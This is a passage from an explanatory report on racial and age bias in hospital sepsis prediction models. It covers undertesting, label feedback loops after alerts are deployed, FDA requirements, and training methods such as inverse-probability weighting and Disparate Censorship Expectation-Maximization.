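| Men | 3.8% | 0.86 | 64.7% | 15.6% | 16% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.86 | 58.9% | 13.4% | 13% |

The model would have flagged White patients' visits more than twice as often as Black patients' visits. Sensitivity was 3.4 points lower for Black patients, but only 77 of their visits had a sepsis label, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The gap between women and men is based on more cases and is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

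Age made a much larger difference. At the same threshold, the model caught 67.1% of septic visits by patients over 69, but only 35.2% (19 of 54) of those by patients under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older group's non-septic visits and fewer than 1% of the younger group's. A single threshold gives older patients far more alerts, both true and false, so if one racial group is younger than another, it will have fewer alerts for that reason alone.

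### Why a group with less recorded sepsis can have a higher AUC

In both sets of hospitals, the AUC was higher for Black patients than for White patients. The AUC also depends on how easy the non-septic patients are to recognize, so the model may not be better at recognizing sepsis in Black patients. Dutta and colleagues' results by triage score show how strong this effect can be.

| Triage category | Labeled septic | AUC |
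|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 |

Nearly everyone in the most urgent category is seriously ill, so septic patients are hard to tell from the rest. In the least urgent category, most patients have minor problems and get very low scores. A group that makes more visits for minor problems will therefore tend to have a higher AUC, even if the model is no more accurate for the seriously ill patients in that group.

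Undertesting can also raise a group's AUC. Suppose 60 patients in a group have sepsis. The model scores each of the 40 with clear signs above 95% of the non-septic patients, and each of the 20 with vague signs above 60% of them. If all 60 have a sepsis label, the AUC is (40 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.60) ÷ 60, or 0.83. If doctors test only 5 of the 20 patients with vague signs, they miss the other 15 cases, and the same model's AUC rises to (40 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.60) ÷ 45, or about 0.91.

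An audit could find a higher AUC in the group with less recorded sepsis whether that group was tested fairly or seriously undertested. Sensitivity by group can't distinguish these cases, because it is calculated only among patients with recorded sepsis.

### Labeled sepsis rates by race

The patient counts that Wong and colleagues published allow a comparison of labeled sepsis rates by race. The table adds three other evaluations of Epic's models. The rates for the four systems in the Wong study leave out patients excluded under the first-hour rule.

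| | Black patients | White patients | Black rate as a share of White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 2.8% | 4.5% | 61% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 3.0% | 6.8% | 45% |
| Emory | 3.0% | 4.9% | 61% |
| MetroHealth | 1.3% | 2.3% | 54% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.1% | 3.3% | 64% |
| Three hospitals near Boston | 1.9% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Two Houston county departments | 3.2% | 3.8% | 85% |

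In the Wong study, Black patients' visits had a sepsis label less often than White patients' visits at all four health systems. The combined rates were 2.1% and 4.2%. Part of this difference arises because most of the Black patients went to Emory and MetroHealth, where sepsis labels were less common for everyone. If Black patients' visits had been labeled as often as White patients' visits to the same system, about 3,130 would have had a sepsis label. The actual number was 1,824, or 42% fewer.

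The gap was much smaller in Houston. Ostermayer and colleagues report a P value of 0.2 for race, which would mean chance could explain the differences, but this doesn't fit the counts in their table. A difference of 0.6 percentage points would rarely arise by chance with 43,837 visits by Black patients and 14,979 by White patients.

At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis rate among Black patients was 64% of the rate among White patients under Sepsis-3, 65% under the CDC definition and 61% under a computerized version of Medicare's criteria. All three definitions depend on tests that clinicians order, so their agreement does not rule out undertesting of Black patients.

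### What the rates cannot show

The rates are not adjusted for age, the reason for the visit or the severity of illness. Age is the most obvious omission. Across the four systems in the Wong study, the median age was 63 to 68 for patients with sepsis and 45 to 50 for those without. In the three hospitals near Boston, 0.7% of visits by the youngest patients had a sepsis label, compared with 2.7% in the middle age group and 7.0% among the oldest.

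At those three rates, age alone could create a gap between groups even if testing didn't differ. Suppose the youngest, middle and oldest patients make up 20%, 50% and 30% of one group's visits, and 35%, 50% and 15% of another's. The labeled sepsis rates would be 3.6% and 2.6%, so the second group's rate would be about three-quarters of the first's. These age mixes are invented, but Chang and colleagues found that the median White emergency patient was nine years older than the median Black patient at the two hospitals they studied.

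Undertesting at the levels measured so far would explain much less of the gap. The highest earlier estimate for Boston was that undertesting removes 18% of Black patients' sepsis labels. If that were true at MetroHealth, restoring the missing labels would raise the rate for Black patients from 1.3% to 1.5%, still far below the 2.3% for White patients. Differences in age, complaint and severity probably account for most of the rest, unless undertesting is much more common than the matched comparisons found. Unnecessary cultures for White patients could also widen the gap by adding false labels.

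Undertesting could still matter even if it explains only a small part of the gap between groups. A modest loss of sepsis labels changes which patients near the alert threshold are flagged, and large differences in age or presenting complaint can easily hide this effect.

### Whether sepsis is more common in Black Americans

These rates seem to contradict many past studies. Valley and Cooke (2015), in *The epidemiology of sepsis*, note that most studies had found nearly twice as much sepsis in Black Americans as in White Americans, and higher mortality. They were commenting on a new study by Moore and colleagues that had found the opposite.

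Moore and colleagues followed volunteers from REGARDS, a long-term stroke study with participants across the United States, for nearly ten years. They read the medical records of the volunteers' hospital visits instead of relying on billing codes. Black participants were significantly less likely than White participants to come to hospital with an infection or sepsis.

Valley and Cooke suggest several reasons for the disagreement. The older studies counted sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals differ in how readily they use the sepsis code. If hospitals that treat more Black patients use it more often, the studies would overstate sepsis in Black patients. The older studies also counted every episode, including sepsis that began during a hospital stay, while Moore and colleagues counted only a person's first arrival at hospital with infection or sepsis. Black patients return to hospital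 more often after sepsis, so counting only first episodes would lower their share of the cases.

The volunteers' ages could matter too. REGARDS enrolled only people over 45 and included a disproportionate number of Black women. Earlier studies had found the largest racial differences in younger adults, especially men between 35 and 44. Valley and Cooke concluded that the answer had become uncertain and called for a large study that would follow people over time and measure sepsis directly.

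The rates from the Epic evaluations can't settle this dispute because they are per hospital visit, while the older studies estimated sepsis per person. A group can have a lower rate per visit but a higher rate per person. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 people. The first makes 30,000 emergency visits a year, 4% of them for sepsis, which gives 1,200 cases. The second makes 80,000 visits, 2% of them for sepsis, which gives 1,600 cases. The second group has half the rate per visit but a third more sepsis per person.

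These methods all miss septic patients whom no clinician recognized, because billing codes and charts both depend on what the treating staff noticed. If doctors undertest Black patients, all the studies would underestimate sepsis in that group, including those that found a higher rate.

Whether a prediction model's lower average score for Black patients is an error depends on their true rate of sepsis per visit. If that rate is about half the White rate, as the labels suggest, the lower average scores are correct, and raising them would mainly produce false alarms. If undertesting causes part of the difference in labeled rates, the model misses patients it should flag. A developer can't tell which is true from the labels.

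### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Doctors order the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, like a laboratory test, rather than having it score every patient in the background. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it for adults in the emergency department or hospital when a doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture (FDA, 2024).

The software uses up to 22 measurements and needs 12 of them to give a result. These include blood pressure, white cell and platelet counts, creatinine and two blood markers of infection and inflammation. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, the screen lists any missing tests and shows "No Result" if the required values do not arrive within three and a half hours. Everyone who gets a score has therefore had the same basic tests, so the model can learn less from missing tests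 than a model that scores everyone.

Another advantage is that Prenosis trained the model only on patients with a blood culture order, and hospitals use it only on such patients. Its training data therefore included no patients who were labeled as not having sepsis because they had no culture.

A patient without a culture order gets no score from the tool. Beth, whose doctor attributed her confusion to dehydration, would not have had one. In the matched Boston visits, Black patients had about 8% fewer cultures than White patients, so if doctors used the tool for every patient with a culture, about 8% fewer Black patients than White patients would get a score. Unequal testing would affect who gets a score more than what the score is. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues acknowledge in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that some patients with suspected infection may not have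 had a blood culture.

Bhargava and colleagues trained the model on 2,366 patients, of whom 82.5% were White, 13.3% Black and 0.5% (12 patients) Asian. Software labeled the training data by applying the Sepsis-3 rule to the records. Physicians labeled the validation data by reading the charts and deciding whether an infection had caused organ failure, which removes some of the false labels that the rule produces. The model's AUC was 0.81 among 698 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied training data.

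The FDA's summary reports that physicians at a patient's own hospital made these decisions, so Prenosis had physicians at other hospitals review 70 of the cases. They agreed on 68. This is good evidence that physicians read the same chart in the same way, but both groups depended on what the treating staff had recorded.

According to the summary, Prenosis also submitted results by age, sex and race, but the summary doesn't include figures for each race alongside the main results. The validation group was too small for a precise comparison between races. Of the 698 patients, 151 had sepsis and 154 were Black. If sepsis was equally common in all groups, about 33 of the Black patients had it. The tool placed 82% of all septic patients in its two highest risk categories. With 33 cases, an estimate of that share among Black patients would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

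*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 6,027 patients at seven hospitals, of whom 35.2% met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Again, every patient had a blood culture order, so comparisons within this sample, including the paper's own analysis of AUC by sex, age and race or ethnicity, leave out patients whose doctors did not order one. Eight of the study's 21 authors work for Prenosis, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

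### Other tools

Other hospitals use models such as the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch. Wong and colleagues note that all three have higher reported overall AUCs than Epic's second version. An overall AUC can't show whether a tool works equally well for all groups, so a hospital choosing between them would need the results, sepsis rate and alert rate for each group.

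*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, the San Diego study of a language model added to a sepsis alert, reports the racial makeup of its patients. African American patients made up 10% of septic visits and 9.4% of other visits in the development data, and 7.2% and 7.9%, respectively, in a later period. Their labeled sepsis rate was therefore about the same as everyone else's, unlike in the Epic evaluations.

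The San Diego study included only selected emergency visits, and about one in six involved sepsis, compared with one in 14 or fewer in the Epic evaluations. Excluding the many minor visits may shrink the gap, which would fit the idea that much of it comes from differences in why patients came in. But African American patients had only about 29 septic visits in the first period and 10 in the second, so the rates are imprecise.

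### What federal device rules require

The FDA's 2024 order for the ImmunoScore also set requirements for later software of the same type. Manufacturers must test their product on a representative population, report its performance for relevant demographic groups, and analyze what happens when inputs are missing. They must also justify the method used to decide who had sepsis. This requirement comes closest to addressing biased labels, which a rule covering only a model's input variables, such as a ban on using race, would leave unchanged. Product labeling must identify groups by age, gender, race or ethnicity for which the tool may work less well, and manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after sale. These requirements apply only to products that go through FDA review. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using sepsis tools without such a review, although FDA guidance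 from 2022 had said that software giving a risk score should be regulated as a medical device. In 2026, Watson and colleagues still described most automated sepsis alerts as not FDA-authorized.

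## What happens to testing and labels once alerts are running

Once a hospital turns on a sepsis tool, its alerts influence the test orders behind the labels on which the hospital later judges or retrains it. Chang and colleagues warned in 2022 that this could become a harmful loop, in which a less-tested group gets fewer alerts and so continues to be tested less. They presented the loop as a hypothesis, and the evidence for its links is uneven:

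- Alerts lead to earlier tests and antibiotics. Researchers have observed this for sepsis, mostly in patients whom staff eventually recognized as septic.
- Extra tests produce extra sepsis labels. This follows from the way the labels work, and recorded sepsis did rise after a change in Medicare policy.
- Hospitals judge and retrain models on labels that alerts have influenced. This has happened with Epic's model, but the evidence that it distorts a model comes from simulations of other conditions.
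- A group with fewer labels then gets fewer alerts and fewer tests. This is an inference.

### From alert to test order

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. With an alert system, staff were 1.18 times as likely to take a blood culture on time, 1.52 times as likely to give antibiotics on time and 1.81 times as likely to measure lactate on time. For electronic alerts alone, the figures were 1.14, 1.24 and 1.77. The results varied widely between studies, and only one study randomly assigned patients to alerts.

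Patients also died less often where hospitals used alerts (risk ratio 0.81), but better recognition could explain part of that. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* that programs to improve sepsis care usually lead staff to recognize milder cases. Adding milder cases lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody's outcome changes.

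Most of the pooled studies included only patients with diagnosed or suspected sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a before-and-after study of the COMPOSER alert at two San Diego emergency departments, also included only septic patients, 6,217 in all. Such studies can show that alerts speed up testing, but not how often an alert leads to a culture for someone like Beth, who otherwise wouldn't have had one. The randomized trial is more useful for that question because it selected patients by the tool's warning.

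### From test order to label

Doctors often order the blood tests that reveal organ failure after they suspect sepsis. Lam and Boussina studied sepsis at two San Diego hospitals, using Medicare's definition. In 48.7% of the emergency department cases, the record showed suspicion of sepsis before it showed organ failure, and these patients had more missing laboratory values. An alert that makes a doctor suspect sepsis could likewise lead to tests that reveal organ failure.

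Doctors recorded sepsis more often after Medicare introduced its SEP-1 measure in October 2015. Barbash, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Medicare's Sepsis Reporting Policy (SEP-1) and the Documentation*, followed 44,074 patients with suspected infection and organ dysfunction at 11 hospitals. The share whose doctors wrote "sepsis" or "septic" in their notes rose from 32.2% just before the policy to 37.3% two years later. The increase occurred mainly in patients who didn't need drugs to raise their blood pressure. A label based on doctors' wording would therefore have included more mild cases without any change in who was ill.

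More testing can have the same effect on labels that use laboratory results. Rhee and colleagues left high lactate out of their definition of suspected sepsis because lactate testing was already becoming more common, and counting high results would have made sepsis appear to increase.

Some of the extra labels will be wrong. In the earlier invented example, a model raised 150 alerts in 1,000 visits, and 30 of them (20%) were correct. Suppose 12 of the 120 false alarms lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for patients whose chronic kidney disease adds points to their SOFA scores. The Sepsis-3 rule then labels these 12 patients septic, and the hospital counts 42 of the 150 alerts (28%) as correct.

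Treatment can also remove labels. Suppose instead that the 30 patients are about to develop organ failure, and that early antibiotics prevent it in 6 of them. Those 6 never meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the hospital counts only 24 correct alerts, or 16%. The same model looks better when its alerts create false labels and worse when they prevent illness.

### Judging a model that is already in use

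Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured for the second version of Epic's sepsis model by changing when and how often doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. They describe this as a well-known problem with no standard solution, citing a 2025 *NEJM AI* article by Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon.

Three of those four researchers have since proposed a correction for the opposite error, in which successful treatment makes a model look worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, first demonstrate the error with a published prediction model. They simulated treating some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, changing some of their bad outcomes to good ones. The model's measured accuracy fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions had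 not changed. In a further simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated caused errors of about 40% in the measured sensitivity and about 65% in the positive predictive value.

The correction uses CE, the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the tool causes:

CE = (treatment effect after launch × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect before launch × share treated before launch)

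Each treatment effect is an average over the patients who were treated in that period. CE is negative if the tool prevents bad outcomes. The corrected measures are:

positive predictive value = P(outcome | alert) − CE ÷ P(alert)

sensitivity = 1 − P(outcome and no alert) ÷ (P(outcome) − CE)

In the example with 6 prevented cases, CE is −6 ÷ 1,000, or −0.006. The records contain 24 cases with an alert and 20 without. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.16 + 0.006 ÷ 0.15 = 20%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.020 ÷ (0.044 + 0.006) = 60%. Both values match the model's performance before its alerts began to affect care.

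The correction needs an accurate estimate of how well treatment works, which is hard to get from records because doctors choose whom to treat. It also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Finally, it assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts, which is false if a doctor decides not to order a culture because of a low score.

Even a perfect correction for the tool's effect would only recover the labels that doctors would have produced without it, and those labels already miss sepsis in patients whom nobody tested.

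Hospitals could avoid the correction by withholding the tool's scores for a random sample of patients. Comparing them with the other patients would show how many cultures and labels the alerts add in each patient group. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on a tool, because patients without a score might get worse care.

### What level sepsis rates can show

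Wong and colleagues looked for signs that the second version of Epic's sepsis model had changed the labels. At all four health systems, the rate of labeled sepsis after the switch did not differ significantly from the historical rate. The hospitals had also kept the same workflow and changed only which model triggered the alerts. Both facts make a large, sudden effect on labels unlikely.

The comparison has no period without alerts, though. All four systems had used Epic's first model to trigger alerts, so the historical rate already reflects its influence on test orders. The data also cover only a short period immediately after the switch, two months at Emory and four at Michigan. A loop that works through retraining would take longer to appear.

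A steady overall rate can also hide opposite changes in different groups. If the labeled rates in two equally large groups move from 4.0% to 4.2% and from 2.0% to 1.8%, the overall rate stays at 3.0%. Wong and colleagues report each group's rate after the switch, but they compare rates with earlier ones only for each health system as a whole.

### Retraining on labels that alerts have shaped

The four hospital systems may have tuned Epic's second version on records from years when the first version was sending alerts. If so, the second version learned partly from the first version's effects, including any shortage of cultures in groups that the first version rarely flagged. Nobody has reported how much this changed the scores at these hospitals.

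The most direct study of retraining is a simulation using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, summarized in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The researchers simulated retraining a model after it had been in use, creating a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once (OR Manager, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). They concluded that using a model can impair its own later performance and that of other models.

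Deaths are recorded whether or not anyone orders a test, so this simulation shows how predictions change care and outcomes, but not how they change who gets tested. Both effects would influence sepsis labels.

### Three rounds of the loop

An invented example shows how the loop could widen a gap between groups, and how it could narrow one. Its assumptions are:

- Each group has 1,000 septic patients in every round. Those whom doctors test get a sepsis label, and the rest do not.
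- Without alerts, doctors test 80% of septic patients in group 0 and 70% in group 1.
- The hospital trains the model before the first round and again after each round. The share of a group's septic patients who get an alert is 20 percentage points below the share who had a label in the previous round.

So in the first round, 600 septic patients in group 0 and 500 in group 1 get an alert. What happens next depends on how doctors respond.

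Suppose doctors use the scores to guide testing, so they test patients with an alert 20 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. They test patients without an alert 20 percentage points less often, because the low score reassures them. Now suppose the hospital instead has a fixed protocol, under which doctors test every patient with an alert and test the others as they did before. The table shows the number of labeled septic patients in each case.

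| | Scores guide testing: group 0 | Scores guide testing: group 1 | Gap | Fixed protocol: group 0 | Fixed protocol: group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alerts | 800 | 700 | 100 | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Round 1 | 840 | 700 | 140 | 920 | 850 | 70 |
| Round 2 | 856 | 700 | 156 | 944 | 895 | 49 |
| Round 3 | 862 | 700 | 162 | 949 | 909 | 40 |

When scores guide testing, the tool helps group 0 but not group 1, where flagged patients gain exactly as many tests as unflagged patients lose. In each round, the gap between the groups is 100 plus 0.4 times the previous gap. The 100 is the doctors' own difference in testing, and 0.4 is the difference in testing between patients with and without an alert. The gap levels off at about 167. If each lost label meant three fewer alerts for a group instead of one, the multiplier would be 1.2, and the gap would grow until one group had no alerts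 or every patient in the other had one.

Under the fixed protocol, the gap shrinks even though group 1 still gets fewer alerts. Alerts help more in group 1 because doctors would otherwise have missed a larger share of the patients who get them. The gap doesn't close completely because patients without an alert still depend on doctors' judgment.

Nobody has measured how much losing labels reduces a group's alerts in a working sepsis tool, or how often a low score stops a doctor from ordering a test. Prasad and colleagues warn that this second effect, the "awareness deadlock", could make a tool worse than no tool. The example also leaves out false labels, which would become more common under a protocol that requires cultures for everyone flagged.

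### Mandates in New York and from Medicare

Mandates are a source of evidence on whether fixed protocols make care more equal. New York's 2013 regulations require 185 hospitals to follow protocols for detecting and treating sepsis. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures before giving antibiotics, and start broad-spectrum antibiotics.

Staff initially completed the three-hour protocol at similar rates for White patients (60.8%) and Black patients (59.7%), according to Healio's *Sepsis care differs for minority patients* (2019), which reports a study by Corl, Trivedi and colleagues. Over the next two years or so, completion rose by 14.0 percentage points for White patients and 5.3 points for Black patients, which would put the rates at about 75% and 65%. The gains for Hispanic patients (6.7 points) and Asian patients (8.4 points) did not differ significantly from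 the gain for White patients.

Black and White patients in the same hospital had similar improvements, but hospitals with a larger share of Black patients improved less. Completion rose by 9 points where Black patients made up 10% of those with sepsis, and by 2.2 points where they made up half. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that hospitals serving many Black patients had fewer resources, more crowding and fewer nurses per patient.

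A protocol can therefore make testing uniform within each hospital while the gap across the state grows. Data from one hospital would contain little of that gap, but a model trained on pooled records from many hospitals would be exposed to it. The gap in labels would be smaller than the gap in protocol completion, because a culture taken too late for the protocol can still count toward a Sepsis-3 label. The study also covers only patients whom staff had recognized as septic, so it can't show whether the mandate helped staff recognize more cases.

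Brown University's *New initiative improved care for sepsis patients* (2019) reports that the share of septic patients who died in hospital fell from 25.8% to 21.3% among White patients and from 25.4% to 23.1% among Black patients. After adjustment for age, type of infection and other illnesses, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A separate comparison, reproduced in McGowan Institute's *Publication of the month* (2019), found that sepsis deaths fell more in New York, which has rules on sepsis care, than in states without such rules.

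Studies of Medicare's national SEP-1 measure have given little attention to race. Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Staff measured lactate within a day in 61.9% of patients before the measure took effect and 77.9% afterwards, though testing had already been rising. The combined rate of death in hospital and discharge to hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. *The effect of severe sepsis and septic shock management bundle (SEP-1) compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed five studies of the measure's introduction. Only one found a significant fall in deaths, and it did not account for the trend before the measure.

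Rhee and colleagues used race only to adjust their estimates, but in their patient counts, Black patients made up 13.9% of those with suspected sepsis before SEP-1 and 17.6% afterwards. Every patient in the study had a blood culture order, so the rise may mean that doctors began to suspect sepsis in Black patients more often. It could also reflect a change in the mix of hospitals, because only 26 of the 114 supplied data in every quarter.

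### Alerts and care by patient group

There is even less evidence on alerts by race. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Sepsis Diagnosis and Treatment in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 41,164 emergency patients in one large health system that called a sepsis team to the bedside. Times to diagnosis, lactate measurement and fluids did not differ by race. Black patients waited an average of 6 minutes longer for antibiotics, but they were about as likely as other patients to get them within an hour.

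This fits the idea that a fixed response makes care more uniform, but the data don't cover the period before the sepsis team, so there is nothing to compare against. They also include only patients diagnosed with sepsis. Black patients had 1.17 times the odds of being in septic shock on arrival. They may have come to hospital later in their illness, or staff may have missed more of their milder cases, which would make severe cases overrepresented among those diagnosed.

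*Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* by Colacci and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, compares social groups before and after a large academic hospital introduced CHARTwatch with a standard response to alerts. CHARTwatch predicts death or transfer to intensive care on general medical wards. After its introduction, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and gave more antibiotics. Among patients experiencing homelessness, the share with a new order recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while other patients had no significant change.

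More frequent vital sign checks would change a later sepsis model's inputs, and more frequent antibiotics would change its labels. The study did not measure sepsis labels. Because the hospital lacked reliable records of race and language, the researchers used the characteristics of patients' neighborhoods. Deaths, excluding those of patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the changes within individual groups were not statistically significant.

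## Training methods that allow for missing tests

Developers can't test past patients, but they can change how a model learns from the records. Every method for doing this needs an assumption about the untested patients.

### The two simplest choices

Counting untested patients as negative uses every record, but the model then learns the true risk multiplied by the probability of testing, so it underestimates the risk for patients whom doctors test least.

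Developers can avoid that error by training only on tested patients. If the record contains everything that influences both testing and sepsis, the share of tested patients with a given set of inputs who have sepsis equals the true risk for all patients with those inputs. However, the training set is much smaller and less typical. If doctors take cultures from 10% of patients, the model is trained on that 10% and then used to score the other 90%, many of whom are unlike anyone in the training set.

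*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) gives an example of missing outcomes in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained on the remaining patients is unbiased only if outcomes are missing at random. They aren't, because doctors withdraw support from patients who differ clinically from the rest.

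Data from tested patients can give a very misleading picture of risk in the whole population. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) studies breast cancer in British women aged 45 or under. Routine screening in Britain starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are a select group with a much higher risk than other women their age. Among the tested women, cancer risk first rose with age and then fell, although it keeps rising in the whole population.

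### Weighting by the inverse of the testing probability

One common method gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. The developer trains a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, then weights each tested patient by one divided by that chance. A tested patient who had an 80% chance of being tested counts as 1.25 patients, and one who had a 2% chance counts as 50.

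The method is unreliable when some patients are almost never tested. Suppose 1,000 patients have vague signs, 100 of them are septic, and doctors test 20 of the 1,000 at random. Each tested patient is then weighted to count as 50. On average, 2 of the 20 are septic, which gives the correct risk of 10%. But there is a 12% chance that none of them is, and the model then learns that patients with vague signs have no risk. There is also a 13% chance that at least four are, which puts the risk at 20% or more. The weights make the model fit the 20 results more closely, including their random errors, but add no information about these patients.

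Weighting requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has a reasonable chance both of being tested and of not being tested. Chang and Wiens note that if testing probabilities come within a small number η of 0 or 1, the variance of weighted estimates grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (η(1 − η)). That factor is 4 at a testing probability of 50% and 51 at 2%. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no tested patients of that kind to weight. Overlap is often weak in medicine because doctors tend to test only patients who have certain signs.

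### Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization

Chang and Wiens designed a five-step algorithm, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), for records in which untested patients are labeled negative and patient groups are tested at different rates, a pattern Chang and colleagues had named disparate censorship. DCEM keeps all the patients and alternates between estimating the missing labels and retraining the model on those estimates.

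1. Train a sepsis model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a separate model on everyone to predict t̂, the probability that a patient is tested, from the patient's inputs and group. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give every patient a working label Q. For a tested patient, Q is the recorded label. For an untested patient, Q is the current sepsis model's predicted risk. This is the expectation step, or E-step.
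4. Retrain the sepsis model on everyone, using the loss below. This is the maximization step, or M-step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops improving on patients held back for checking.

The patient's group is an input only to the testing model, so the finished sepsis model doesn't need it. For each patient, the M-step adds up two penalties:

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

Here L is the log loss, ŷ is the new prediction and ỹ is the recorded label. When the label is a fraction Q, such as 0.30, the log loss is −Q log ŷ − (1 − Q) log(1 − ŷ), which is lowest when ŷ equals Q.

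The first part of the formula therefore pulls the prediction toward the working label. The second part compares the recorded label with ŷ × t̂, the chance of a positive recorded label if the prediction is right. For an untested patient the recorded label is 0, so the second part becomes −Q log(1 − ŷ × t̂). This grows as ŷ rises, so it pushes the prediction down.

The push is stronger when t̂ is higher. If doctors never test patients like this one, a missing positive label carries no information, and the second part is zero whatever the prediction. If doctors test 80% of such patients, a patient at high risk would usually have a positive label, so a high prediction is a poor fit for a record without one. The strength of the push is Q × t̂ ÷ (1 − ŷ × t̂). With Q and ŷ both at 0.30, it is 0.32 when t̂ is 0.8 and 0.06 when t̂ is 0.2.

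Chang and Wiens want to lower predictions where testing is common because a model trained on unequally tested patients tends to score the heavily tested ones too high relative to the rest. This changes the ranking in the same way as raising predictions where testing is rare.

### One untested patient, worked through

Suppose the E-step gives an untested patient a provisional risk of 0.30. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a quadratic equation for the best new prediction:

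t̂(1 + Q)ŷ² − (1 + 2Qt̂)ŷ + Q = 0

With t̂ = 0.8, this is 1.04ŷ² − 1.48ŷ + 0.30 = 0. Its solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.245.

| Testing probability | Best prediction for the untested patient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 |
| 0.8 | 0.245 |

These numbers apply only to the untested patient. The model has to give the same score to tested patients with the same inputs, but the loss counts them differently. A tested patient with sepsis counts twice, once in each part of the formula, while a tested patient without sepsis counts once.

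Suppose 1,000 patients have identical inputs, 300 of them are septic, and doctors test 800 at random. If the untested patients start from the correct risk of 0.30, the best single score for all 1,000 after one M-step is about 0.42. If doctors test only 200, the score is about 0.33. Both scores are above the true risk, and the error is larger when more patients are tested, which works against the purpose of the penalty.

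This calculation assumes a model flexible enough to fit each kind of patient separately. A neural network trained on limited data carries over what it learns from one kind of patient to another, so experiments are better evidence of how well the algorithm ranks patients. Still, the calculation shows that DCEM's scores should not be read as probabilities. A hospital that wanted to send an alert when a patient's risk reached 5% would have to recalibrate the scores, which would require the true labels.

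### Results on simulated patients

Chang and Wiens first tested DCEM on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. They generated 60,000 patients with two measurements each and split them equally into training, tuning and test sets. A quarter of the patients had the condition, which was twice as common in group 1 as in group 0. The simulated doctors tested a quarter of the patients, testing group 0 at twice the rate of group 1. Chang and Wiens repeated the experiment with 12 versions of the wavy boundary between patients with and without the condition.

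The ROC gap measures bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, and it is zero when the model performs equally well for both. DCEM had a median ROC gap of 0.030 and a median AUC of 0.787. Training only on tested patients gave a higher AUC, 0.815, and treating untested patients as negative gave a much lower one, 0.657.

Further runs in the same setting compared DCEM with related methods and with simplified versions of itself. The ranges cover the 12 versions of the boundary.

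| Method | Median AUC (range) | Median ROC gap (range) |
|---|---|---|
| DCEM | 0.791 (0.763–0.820) | 0.031 (0.019–0.072) |
| DCEM without the second part of the loss | 0.767 (0.733–0.813) | 0.056 (0.016–0.086) |
| Filling in the missing labels once | 0.676 (0.644–0.715) | 0.063 (0.036–0.086) |
| Tested patients only | 0.808 (0.623–0.876) | 0.052 (0.020–0.093) |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.829 (0.598–0.874) | 0.048 (0.020–0.104) |

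Weighting had the best median AUC and the worst minimum. Its success depended on whether the few tested patients in thinly tested regions happened to show where the boundary ran. DCEM was somewhat less accurate in the typical case but avoided the worst results, which is useful because a hospital can't find out in advance which case it is in. The extra part of the loss also nearly halved the ROC gap (second row), although the calculation for identical patients gives no reason to expect that.

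DCEM's advantage depended on how many patients doctors tested and which group they undertested. When doctors tested fewer than a third as many patients as had the condition, DCEM did worse than other methods on both measures. When they tested at least three times as many, training on tested patients alone was good enough. DCEM's advantage was clearest when doctors undertested the group with more disease. When they undertested the group with less disease, even treating untested patients as negative ranked patients roughly correctly, and other methods matched or beat DCEM on the ROC gap.

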